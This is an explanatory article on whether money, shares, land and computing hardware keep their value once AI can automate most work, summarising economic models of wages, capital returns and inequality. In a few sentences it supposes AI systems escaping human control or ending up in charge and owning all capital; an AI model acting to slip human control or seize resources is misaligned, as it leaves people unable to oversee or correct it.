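# Whether money and property rights keep their value under transformative AI

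## What does it mean for money or property to keep its value?

The future value of money and property is disputed in the economics and governance of artificial intelligence. Most people today live on wages. If AI systems came to do all or nearly all economically useful work, and people survived, wages might disappear and income would go to the owners of companies, machines, data centres and land. On one view, what a person owned beforehand would matter more than it ever has. Another view is that existing deeds and bank balances would be worthless, because nobody with power would have a reason to honour them.

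The current debate dates from December 2024, when Rudolf Laine, a writer on AI, published an essay disputing the common claim that "money won't matter" after advanced AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has warned investors that it is hard to know what role money will play in such a world. Laine argued that money would buy results more easily, because its owner could hire thousands of AI workers, while people without money would lose the bargaining power their work gives them. A year later, the economist and podcaster duo Trammell and Patel (2025) went further in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, concluding that without heavy redistribution, nearly everything would end up belonging to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs. Their critics doubt that human property law would last long enough for this, and a separate group thinks that saving up for such a world is a mistake even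 if the law does last.

### Transformative AI, full automation and takeoff

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives this rough definition and some tests, any one of which would probably be enough. AI might do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that transforms the world. It might do the tasks that make up most full-time jobs, or that account for more than half of all wages, for about what people cost. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive the change by itself.

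Later definitions of transformative AI are more specific. *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, adds that the change happens much faster than the earlier revolutions did. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a threshold, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports as productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical average. Productivity doubles in about 70 years if it grows 1 percent a year, and in about 14 years if it grows 5 percent.

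Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI is deliberately broad and does not require artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can. This matters for property because a leap in surveillance alone could change how easily a government finds, guards or seizes what people own, even if most of them stayed in paid work.

Full automation is a narrower and more demanding idea. It is the state in which machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, without human labour. Trammell and Patel use the phrase this way, with the further condition that capital is abundant. The definition allows for close substitutes, which matters because people may always prefer to watch human athletes, and no machine can be a human athlete. But if audiences find some machine-made entertainment nearly as good, they will not devote an ever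 larger share of their spending to the human kind, and human labour will not hold back the rest of the economy. Trammell and Patel allow that people might go on working under full automation, even at very high wages, though production would no longer need them. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, similarly defines AGI as what makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power.

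Takeoff is the period in which AI capability rises rapidly, partly because AI is doing AI research. Whether money keeps its value during takeoff is a separate question from whether it keeps its value afterwards. Money might buy great influence during takeoff and very little afterwards, or it might buy almost none during takeoff but determine who gets what once events settle.

### Money, claims, machines and land

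Suppose four people each have $400,000, one in the bank, one in shares, one in computer servers and one in farmland. They are equally rich now, but under transformative AI their wealth could quickly diverge.

The bank balance is money, a fixed number of dollars whose value depends on what sellers will give for them. If prices double, it buys half as much. The shares are a financial claim, a right to part of what a company earns after paying its workers, lenders and taxes, and usually a right to vote. The shareholder can't take a machine from the factory. She depends on the company to honor her claim and on the courts to enforce it. If a rival ruins the company, she loses even when the economy as a whole is doing well.

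Servers are productive assets that keep computing regardless of who owns them or what happens to the dollar, but they lose value as they age. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the processors used for AI lose about 30 percent of their value each year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5 to 10 percent for capital in general. At that rate, servers are worth about a sixth of their starting value after five years, so an owner has to keep buying new ones to maintain their stake. Land hardly wears out, and nobody can make much more of it, so its price depends on how people or robots would use it.

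Economists usually use "capital" to mean everything productive other than human labour, such as servers and land, plus financial claims on those things, such as shares. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from using "money" to mean both capital and money in the strict sense, such as dollars. Someone can consistently believe that dollars will become worthless and that data centres will become extremely valuable.

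*Money and Property*, by the legal scholars Yuille and Grey, argues that law and state power define both money and property rights, and that each depends on the other. Their clearest example is the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution. It lets the government take a person's land for public use if it pays just compensation, which courts take to mean the market price in cash. So even a landowner who distrusts the dollar still depends on its value. If the government took a farm and paid in dollars that no longer bought anything, it could satisfy the letter of the clause and leave the owner with nothing.

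### How much, what share, and who is in control

Suppose a family's wealth grows tenfold while the world's grows a hundredfold. The family can buy ten times as much as before, but its share of all wealth has fallen by nine tenths. Its wealth has kept its value if the family wants a comfortable house and good medicine, but not if it wants a say in what happens to the world or the best beach on the coast.

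Trammell and Patel say explicitly that their advice on getting and keeping a fortune is for people who care about how their wealth compares with other people's, not about how much they can buy. Much of the disagreement over their essay is about which of these matters. In *Dos Capital*, a reply published the same week, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he would gladly accept a world where other people owned galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and neither he nor his family aged or died. According to Zvi, Patel finds it hard to justify heirs owning galaxies even if everyone else lives on the equivalent of millions of dollars a year.

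Legal title to an asset also differs from enforceable control over it. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort proposals for sharing the wealth by how much control each would give ordinary people. A universal basic income gives them cash from the state but no control beyond their votes. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder on their behalf, so dividends continue even if the company moves abroad. "Universal basic capital" puts the shares in each citizen's own name. The proposal that gives the most control is a device that would let a machine's owner direct it, switch it off or destroy it, an idea Trammell and Ho admit may sound cartoonish.

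In a simplified case, two people might draw identical incomes from the same robots, one because she owns shares and the other because nobody can run the robots without her. The shareholder's income depends on a court being willing to enforce her claim, while the other person can switch the robots off without a court's help.

How much this matters is debatable. Trammell and Ho point out that every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, mainly the old, and that these payments need not stop. But such payments have so far existed only in countries where the state still needs its workers and voters, many of whom expect to draw a pension themselves.

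### Three conditions

Wealth held today will be worth something after transformative AI only if the asset still yields something, some power enforces the owner's claim to it, and there is something worth buying with the proceeds.

An asset can stop producing income while its owner's rights to it remain intact, which leaves those rights useless. A company's shares become worthless if AI systems make its product for free, and an office tower empties if there are no office workers.

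The sharpest disagreement is over enforcement. A property right is a claim to use something, sell it, and exclude others from it, backed by a power that is willing and able to enforce the claim. Without that power, the owner has only paperwork. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, compares relying on human property law against a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond ours in nearly every field) to waving a written claim of ownership at the sea. Zvi quotes him with approval, along with Oliver Habryka's remark that property has not historically been robust to changes of this size.

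AI could also strengthen the enforcement of property rights. Trammell and Patel note that a robotic military, obedient to a state or a ruling elite, would make revolutions much easier to put down. Such an army could protect property better than any past police force. Its commander could just as easily use it to seize all property, since they would no longer need human soldiers, taxpayers or the goodwill of the rich.

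Money keeps its value only if there is something worth buying with it. More money is worth nothing to a person who already has everything it could buy. It can also be worth nothing to someone who wants things that are not for sale, such as a post in government or the favour of whoever runs the AI systems.

The conditions multiply rather than add. If a portfolio will grow a hundredfold but has only a one-in-ten chance of surviving as a legal claim, its expected size is ten times the original, but the owner has a nine-in-ten chance of ending up with nothing. If a hundredfold fortune would hardly improve her life beyond what a tenfold one would, the small chance of getting it does little to make up for the large chance of losing everything.

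### Four outcomes

Whether those conditions hold depends mostly on who, or what, has power afterwards.

- Humanity dies out. Every claim lapses, because nobody is left to hold it.
- People survive, but AI systems are in charge. A claim is worth whatever those systems choose to honour.
- A few people control the AI systems and through them everything else. A claim is worth what those few allow, and knowing them may be worth more than any portfolio.
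- A market order continues, under law that people still make. A claim carries over, less tax, and its size depends on which assets the owner picked.

Trammell and Patel's conclusion belongs to the last of these. Zvi agrees that it follows from their premises, which he calls basic maths, but he disputes the premises they leave unstated: that the world goes on supporting people, that people remain the main owners of capital and can still make sensible decisions about it, and that private claims hold indefinitely and at any scale. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Zvi quotes, finds this combination of assumptions odd. He thinks AI that capable would more likely escape human control, and that if it brought abundance instead, people's idea of property would change considerably.

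These outcomes can overlap. Zvi argues that if the law let AI systems own property, they would end up with all the capital, even if the law still upheld every human's property rights. Zvi also expects that a democracy facing extreme inequality would redistribute wealth on a massive scale, perhaps by outright confiscation, so the largest fortunes could shrink even in a market economy run by voters.

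People often argue about only some of the four without saying so. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a post on the LessWrong forum that uses the French Revolution as a comparison, explicitly assumes an AI that does not set out to depopulate the world. Anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than not will find the post's question beside the point, but that objection is about AI and doesn't address how property behaves among survivors.

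### What "money won't matter" can mean

The remark Laine set out to rebut contains several claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

Taken literally, the claim that money will become obsolete means that there will be no prices, and that a single AI system would plan production and distribute the results. The standard objection to central planning comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that knowledge of what people want and what things cost is scattered among millions of people, and that markets use it better than any central office can. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a chapter in which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that if machines can extract local knowledge and process it at scale, central planning might outperform markets for the first time. The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won’t Make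 Money Obsolete* argues that people will still need money because the future stays uncertain however much an economy produces. They will therefore want insurance and credit, which both need a unit of account. Access to some things will also stay restricted, and money is a convenient way to decide who gets it.

That is a fair case for the survival of some kind of money, but it doesn't show that today's dollars will keep their value. Trammell and Patel point out that even if the state owned every machine, AI entrepreneurs could still compete with one another and use prices to guide their decisions. Prices could therefore remain in use even if private fortunes disappeared.

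More often people mean that everyone will have plenty, so savings will make little difference to how anyone lives. This is arithmetically possible, since, as Zvi points out, a tiny tax on an enormous economy would be enough to keep every living person in great comfort. But someone would still have to levy the tax. Zvi adds that falling prices alone will not feed a person who has neither wages nor capital.

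The last version is advice that saving now to spend after the transition is a poor plan. This can be true even if prices still exist and wealth buys more than ever, because a dollar may do more good, or bring more pleasure, before the transition than after. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in reply to Laine, who answered that he had never meant to recommend hoarding.

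## What happens to the return on capital when machines can do all the work?

Wealth is worth carrying through the transition only if it keeps earning a return. In ordinary economics, the more machines there are, the less each extra one earns. A barber gets a great deal out of her first pair of scissors and almost nothing out of her tenth. The extra output from one more unit of capital is called its marginal product, and where firms compete, this is roughly what the owner earns on it before wear and tear. So in a world with a hundred times as many machines, owning them could earn very little. But machines could also keep earning if they no longer need human workers to operate them.

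### Complements and substitutes

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, the number that says how easily capital replaces labour. It appears in a standard formula for what an economy can produce, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Output = (a·Kʳ + (1 − a)·Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and a is a weight for how much capital matters. The elasticity is σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of using machines, firms raise the number of machines per worker by σ percent. When firms pay for capital and labour at their marginal products, income divides like this:

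Capital income ÷ labour income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)ʳ

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is below 1, accumulating capital reduces the share of income that goes to its owners. If σ is above 1, their share grows, and if σ is exactly 1, it stays the same however much capital there is.

A small example shows how much this matters. Labour stays fixed at 1, the capital weight is one third, and output starts at 1.

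| Capital | Capital share, elasticity 0.5 | Return per unit, elasticity 0.5 | Capital share, elasticity 2 | Return per unit, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.33 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.007 | 61% | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.00007 | 83% | 0.13 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 1.5 times its starting level, no matter how much capital there is. The owners' combined income falls to about a fifth of its starting level when capital has grown tenfold, and to about a forty-fifth when it has grown a hundredfold. Wages more than double in both cases.

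With an elasticity of 2, output rises sixteenfold by the last row, and most of it goes to the machines' owners. Wages still quadruple, so a collapsing labour share doesn't by itself mean that workers get poorer. The return on each machine falls here too, but towards a floor of about 0.11.

### When capital makes more capital

The floor exists because with an elasticity above 1, the economy can get by on capital alone. In the extreme case labour drops out of the formula altogether:

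Output = A × K

A is a constant, the yearly output of one unit of capital, so doubling the number of machines doubles output. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, describes A as the number of robots that one robot can build in a given period if it does nothing else. Robot factories don't have to compete for workers, so the thousandth is as productive as the first, and the return on capital stops falling as capital accumulates. The real interest rate, which is roughly A minus the fraction of the machinery that wears out each year, also stops falling.

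An economy like this can grow just by saving. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive the rate:

Growth = (A − δ − ρ)/η

Here δ is the rate at which machines wear out, ρ is people's impatience, and η is how strongly they prefer smooth consumption over time. With illustrative values of 40 percent for A, 10 percent for δ, 2 percent for ρ, and 2 for η, the interest rate is 30 percent and growth is 14 percent a year without any further inventions. An invention that raises A would raise the growth rate permanently.

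If the machinery instead lost 30 percent of its value each year, as AI processors do on one estimate, the interest rate in the example would drop to 10 percent and growth to 4 percent. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, lists how fast equipment wears out and how easily machines replace workers as separate parts of this debate. An owner could benefit from machines that easily replace workers and still do badly because those machines lose value quickly.

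### Wrong about the past, right about the future

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy redistribution interrupt it, because the rich save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. His evidence included American university endowments. The largest earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, probably because they could pay for better managers and had access to more kinds of investment.

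This can widen income inequality without limit only if capital easily replaces labour. If it doesn't, rich families who all save more will drive down the return on their savings and push up everyone else's wages. Trammell and Patel compare these families to the owners of oases in a desert. One owner who digs a new oasis gets richer, but if all the owners dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes nearly free and the benefit goes to the people who drink it.

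Trammell and Patel think this is what happened. They rely partly on a review by Knoblach and colleagues (2019), which covered 2,419 estimates of the elasticity from 77 studies. It found that, at least for the United States, capital has not been a good substitute for labour. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. The capital share in rich countries has also stayed between 20 and 40 percent, though the stock of machines has grown enormously.

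Another clue is that inventors have mostly tried to save labour. If a firm had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same jobs, a 1 percent improvement in the robots would be worth ten times as much as a 1 percent improvement in the workers. Inventors facing that choice would have concentrated on the robots.

Piketty's evidence for easy substitution came from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century. Both countries had less capital relative to output than before or since, and capital's share of income dipped. If capital and labour were complements, that share should have risen. Trammell and Patel answer that governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite Rognlie (2014), who found that the pattern reverses after correcting for depreciation and prices and excluding housing.

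They acknowledge in a footnote that the American capital share has recently risen to as much as 44 percent in the nonfarm business sector, which is more awkward for them. It isn't clear how much of the rise is real. In a June 2026 conversation between Patel, Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, one of the speakers mentioned research that found no fall in labour's share if the accounting rules stay the same.

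All 2,419 estimates come from economies in which machines needed people, so they can't settle what happens once machines can do all the work. Trammell and Patel base their forecast on the premise that full automation will come and will change the elasticity. They cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers for the date. The combined answers gave a 25 percent chance that machines will be able to fully automate all human work by 2058, and a 50 percent chance by just after 2100.

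### How labour could stop being scarce

Korinek and Suh have a model in which the change happens abruptly, even though tasks always combine into finished goods in the same way. They divide all work into small tasks that differ in complexity. The tasks are complements, so neglecting some of them limits total output. Machines can do any task up to a certain complexity, and people do the rest. In the tasks machines can do, one unit of capital does the work of one unit of labour.

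At first there is plenty of capital for the automated tasks and few people for the others, so a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital. As automation advances, machines spread over more tasks and people crowd into fewer. When the automated fraction reaches K/(K + L), labour is no longer scarce. From then on, some people work on the same tasks as machines, so a unit of either labour or capital earns A.

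In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour, and the tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of only 0.2. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of the tasks. They start to fall at about 83 percent, and by 91 percent they have lost some 85 percent of their value, even though people are still indispensable for the remaining 9 percent of tasks. The earlier rise in wages is therefore a poor guide to how workers fare later. The return on capital keeps rising until automation reaches 91 percent.

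That example holds the amount of capital fixed. In practice, high returns lead people to build more machines, which makes labour scarce again, so wages depend on whether automation outpaces investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios of automation and investment.

The business-as-usual scenario has no upper limit on how complex human tasks can be. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year but never all of them, and wages rise forever at about the pace of the past century. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) cautions in its summary of the model that wages can fall even without full automation if automation goes too fast.

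Two other scenarios cap the complexity of tasks, on the grounds that the human brain can only do so much computing. Full automation arrives within 20 years in one and within 5 in the other, matching the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. The economy grows up to ten times faster than under business as usual, and wages collapse as full automation approaches. Korinek and Suh prove that no pattern of saving can prevent the collapse. In the fourth scenario, AI automates a large batch of tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of others, perhaps because law or custom protects them. Wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up.

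Korinek and Suh assumed a distribution of task complexity instead of measuring it, and their dates come from one scientist's guess. Their scenarios therefore show what each view of automation implies for wages, but not which view is correct.

### Wages tied to the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) makes weaker assumptions about how the economy fits together. His two main premises are that some finite amount of computing power can do every kind of work, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, as well as therapy and nursing, where he thinks enough computing could make up for the missing human touch.

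He separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while the rest of the economy expands. Energy, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts are probably supplementary. He suspects academic economics is supplementary too. Over time the economy automates every bottleneck but may leave some supplementary work to people, because they do it cheaply enough.

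If all work is bottleneck work, the long-run result is simple:

Output = A × (computing power + the computing power needed to replace all human workers)

Before AGI, labour and machines raise each other's value, but once machines can do all the work, their contributions to output simply add together. A worker then earns the value of the computing power needed to do her job. Her wage doesn't fall to zero, because that computing power has other uses, but it no longer rises with the economy. Supplementary workers earn less than the value of the computing power that could do their jobs, since otherwise firms would replace them. As computing power grows, labour's share of income approaches zero.

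Restrepo's own figures suggest that this could take a while. He puts the world's current computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, which makes all the world's computers equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 people. To match eight billion brains, capacity would have to double about 16 to 23 times. The comparison is rough, because AI might need much more or much less computing than a brain to do the same job. He also cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, which would make the contribution of human labour negligible.

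Restrepo sounds more optimistic about wages than Korinek and Suh. He proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. Workers could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy must pay them at least that much. But his proof compares wages after AGI with those in an economy that has no computing power, where labour is the only scarce input. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers also earn the same wage, A, when nothing is automated and when everything is. Wages collapse from the high level they reach in between, when people work with a large stock of machines that can't do their jobs. Today's workers are somewhere in between, so Restrepo's proof doesn't rule out a fall in their pay. He notes that the argument also fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for other scarce resources.

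In Restrepo's model, the price of computing power settles at a positive constant. If computing power is what limits automation, its price starts higher and falls to that level, so early owners earn the most per unit. Korinek and Suh likewise expect that computing equipment may earn very high returns at first and later no more than any other capital. But Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given and doesn't model what it costs to build. He finds that nearly all income will go to computers as a group, which is compatible with poor profits on any particular data centre.

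### Who would end up owning everything?

If nearly all income comes from capital, the distribution of income will resemble the distribution of wealth. Economists measure inequality in both with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If every household held its wealth in the same fund, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as wages dwindled.

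Trammell and Patel expect even greater income inequality, because households hold different kinds of assets. Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and it would probably gain less value than companies would. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the public shares that households hold, and the bottom half own 1 percent. Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient for share ownership is well over 0.9, and they use 0.95 to illustrate where the coefficient for income might settle. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

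Inequality would stabilize only if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had no good or bad luck. If two families start with equal wealth, and one's grows 9 percent a year while the other's grows 7 percent, the first will be about six times as rich as the second after a century. In the past, large savings pushed down returns and raised wages, which helped the family that was behind, but saving has neither effect when output is proportional to capital.

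Trammell and Patel conclude that, over a long enough time, almost everything will belong to people who were very rich at the start, save nearly all their income, and invest to maximise long-run growth. The Kelly rule is the formula for investing this way. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. A gambler who never bets gains nothing, and one who stakes everything each time is soon ruined. If she stakes half her money each time, it typically shrinks by about 3 percent a toss. If she follows the Kelly rule and stakes a fifth, it typically grows by 2 percent a toss. When everyone has the same savings rate and investment opportunities, the chance that investors who roughly follow this rule end up with almost everything approaches certainty over time.

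The rich may have investment opportunities that others lack, since some of the fastest-growing firms are open only to large private investors. Their heirs will also face little competition from newcomers. Entrepreneurs have regularly become wealthy, but under full automation, AI systems that people already own will do the work of entrepreneurs.

Poor countries would also lose their way of catching up. For about 75 years their economies have grown faster on average than those of rich countries, because imported machines and methods could make their many workers more productive. If machines didn't need workers, a country's income would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Young people would be in a similar position. Today they earn wages, save, and own capital by the time they are old. Without wages they would depend on what their parents gave them, and a family that spent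 its fortune could almost never earn it back.

This argument assumes that governments don't tax capital heavily and that people still own the machines. It is strongest in explaining how compounding works, but weaker over long periods because it requires the same rules and the same few saving habits to last for generations.

### Would something else hold growth back?

A single essential input that machines can't provide would change the result. If that input were human labour, wages would take much of the gain, as they have in the past, and the return on capital would keep falling as machines accumulated. Full automation by definition removes the need for labour, but no industry has come close to it yet. According to the speakers in the June 2026 conversation with Patel, about half of what buyers spend on American computers and electronics still pays for labour somewhere along the supply chain.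 That share has been very stable, even though one might expect the industry to be among the most automated.

The bottleneck could also be a natural resource, such as minerals or land. Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource to their model and find that it can hold back growth until the economy stagnates, with wages collapsing anyway. That would be bad for owners of machines as well as for workers, though not for the resource's owners. Trammell and Patel think the limit is far off, since natural resources receive only about 5 percent of world income today. They accept that this share would presumably rise to 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories ever filled the planet. The return on capital is therefore constant only during a long middle period, and none of the models here includes an estimate of its length.

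Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviews recent research on growth and calls the possible paths of output after AGI "radically assumption-sensitive". Ruan's examples include a 2026 paper in which Charles Jones contrasts explosive growth with growth limited by bottlenecks, and another in which Tom Davidson sets out the demanding conditions under which automated AI research would produce an explosion.

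Capital can also lose value when people run out of uses for it. In the same conversation, Patel cited a finding by Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. The value of each new transistor has fallen so fast that total spending hasn't kept up with the economy. AI may have reversed this for now. Renting an H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, costs more than it did three years ago, even though chips have become better and far more plentiful, because better AI models have given people more to do with it.

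### Goods that people value because people make them

Some things lose their point if a machine provides them. Trammell, whose joint essay with Patel predicts that capital will take everything, has worked out how such goods could prove it wrong. He imagines people who get satisfaction from machine-made goods, K, and from human-made ones, L:

Satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

These people care much more about machine-made goods than human-made ones, which can never add more than a tenth as much to their satisfaction. But they tire of machine-made goods as the supply grows, while human labour stays at 1 per person. Labour's share of spending therefore rises from 9 percent when K is 1 to 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

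This would leave the owners of machines able to hire less human labour as their output grew. Suppose their robots could go on building more robots at a constant rate forever. The return on capital would never fall when measured in robots, but it would collapse when measured in concerts or haircuts. With K at 5, the entire output of machine-made goods would trade for about nine tenths of the available human labour. With K at 10, output would be twice as large but would trade for only about one eightieth.

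Imas's *What will be scarce?* makes the fullest case that people will want such goods. He uses the term "relational sector" for work in which the person is part of what the customer pays for, such as teaching, nursing, hospitality and therapy. One of his examples is Starbucks, which had been automating its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. He points out that about 40 percent of American workers were farming in 1900 and less than 2 percent are now. Food got cheap, and people spent the savings on other things. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri which found that more than 75 percent of such shifts between sectors happened because people got richer and wanted different things, and only about a quarter because relative prices changed.

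He also has experimental evidence that people value human work differently from AI work. He and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid on art prints, some made by humans and some with AI. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 percent to that of an AI-generated one. In an earlier experiment with Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product once they learned that others, picked at random, could not have it. These results support the idea that people want things partly because others can't get them, and that they find AI products less exclusive. The experiments didn't measure how much of their income people would spend on exclusive things if everything else were almost free.

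Imas expects spending and jobs in rich countries to move towards the relational sector, which already employs nearly 50 million Americans. He thinks this shift will stop labour's share of income from going to zero, but he doesn't claim that labour will keep its present share.

Trammell replies that Imas treats the range of machine-made goods as fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they could want and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Mongolians are now vastly richer but spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors created new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Trammell makes the same objection when Imas uses today's billionaires as a guide to future spending. Billionaires buy a lot of handmade things, but they choose from what is on sale today, and AI would invent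 new products faster than people ever have.

Both cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, yet labour's share of income fell as the country grew richer. It fell because new technology created uses for capital faster than rising incomes created demand for labour. This supports Trammell on which way labour's share moves, but the evidence covers only recent decades and doesn't show that the share would fall to zero.

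Trammell's other objection is that people have limited time, so an hour spent watching a human performer is an hour not spent on something that may be far better in every way except that no human made it. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and he thinks that if they were rich enough, they wouldn't take the human-driven ride even if it were free. This argument seems more convincing for taxis than for friends, nurses or football. Imas said in the June 2026 conversation that economists don't have the data to predict demand for human work, and proposed asking customers what they would pay for the same service with and without a person at each step.

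Even a widespread taste for human company might do little to preserve labour's share of income, because people influence markets in proportion to what they spend. Trammell expects wealth to concentrate among people who compete by investing instead of by hiring musicians or chefs. He argues that once machines can be built without labour, just two people competing to own the larger fortune could in principle push capital's share of income to 100 percent.

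## Which kinds of wealth would gain, and what do markets expect?

Even if capital as a whole took nearly all income, some owners could do much better than others because they hold different assets, such as houses, shares or fields. When robots can build more of something, its price tends to fall towards the cost of building it. The owners who gained most would probably be those with things that an automated economy needs and can't quickly copy, or with shares in companies that keep investing in whatever it needs next.

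### Cash and bonds

The main cost of holding cash would be the return its owner gave up. At a real interest rate of 30 percent, $100 lent for ten years grows to nearly $1,400 in today's purchasing power. If prices rose 2 percent a year, $100 kept in a drawer for those ten years would buy what $82 buys now.

Prices might not rise. If machines produced ten times as much and the amount of money stayed the same, each dollar would buy more. But many central banks aim for inflation of about 2 percent, and they could issue enough money to keep it there. A government short of funds could issue far more than that, making cash and ordinary bonds nearly worthless.

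A bond promises fixed payments, so its price falls when interest rates rise. An inflation-protected bond that pays $1,000 in thirty years is worth about $412 when the real interest rate is 3 percent, but only $57 when it is 10 percent. An owner who holds the bond for all thirty years still gets her $1,000, but she earns much less than people who lend at the new rate. A three-month bond avoids most of this loss, because she soon gets her money back and can lend it at the new rate. Both bonds depend on the government's ability to pay. Faster growth would help it pay, though many governments rely heavily on taxing wages.

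### Houses, farmland and minerals

Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is almost uniquely unsuited to benefit from automation, because it doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy, and the very rich will not want a million ordinary homes around Kansas City. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture at about $920 an acre. Most of the price of a house therefore pays for the building, which slowly wears out, or for being near other people.

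They expect both to matter less over time. That seems right for the building, and for people who pay extra to live near an office. It is less obvious for people who want to live near their friends. A house also still shelters its owner whatever it would sell for, so a fall in its relative price would hurt a family that planned to sell and buy shares much more than one that planned to stay.

Pasture could become very valuable if land ever ran short. Until then, owners of land and minerals have a claim on only the roughly 5 percent of world income that goes to natural resources. Trammell and Patel see few signs of that share returning to its level in the distant past. Some owners could still do well, as in the Gulf states, where American companies are building data centres because of the oil. But the owner of a single mineral risks AI finding a way to do without it.

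Land is also easy to tax. A tax on machines discourages people from building them and encourages moving machines abroad, but a tax on land does neither. If a field can earn at most $100 a year in rent and the government taxes it at $110, the owner loses at least $10 a year, so nobody will want the field even for free.

### Shares in companies

If companies own most of the machines, dividends from a fund that holds every listed company should rise. Some of those companies will fail as newer rivals take their customers, but the fund will also own the rivals once they are listed.

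Such a fund could miss many of the rivals, because they may stay private. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Economists mostly attribute the rise to technology that outsiders find hard to value and that a firm can't describe in public without helping its competitors. Small investors get some exposure to private firms because listed companies own parts of them, as Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. AI might also make private firms easier to value, which would shrink the advantage of the large investors who can study them today.

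A stake in a leading AI developer may bring little control over the company, and the record of earlier inventions casts doubt on whether it would be the best thing to own. Trammell and Patel cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found in 2004 that innovators keep little of the value they create. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who could now ship their goods cheaply, not to the railways' engineers or owners. Developers of a new technology still tend to get more of what it produces than the average firm does.

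This pattern might not carry over to AI. Railways needed farmers and manufacturers to turn cheap transport into profit, whereas an AI company whose systems could run a farm or a factory might go into those businesses itself. But if several companies had equally good systems, competition would push the price of AI work down towards its cost, and their shareholders would earn an ordinary return on a large investment in equipment. Trammell and Patel advise people who are not already among the richest, but want a noticeable share of future wealth, to take unusually large risks with firms like these. They add that most who try will probably go bust.

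### Chips, power plants and computing power as money

The owner of a chip earns what customers pay for the AI work it does. At the 30 percent yearly loss in value given earlier for AI processors, a $10,000 chip has to earn $3,000 in its first year to break even. To match what the owner could have made by lending the money instead, it has to earn $3,300 if the interest rate is 3 percent and $6,100 if it is 31 percent. Chips can earn that much while they are scarce, but a glut or a much better design would quickly leave the owner with a loss.

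One advantage of capital that wears out fast is that its owner can buy the replacement somewhere else. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. She then puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, she needs around a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one, but at 100 percent she needs a year.

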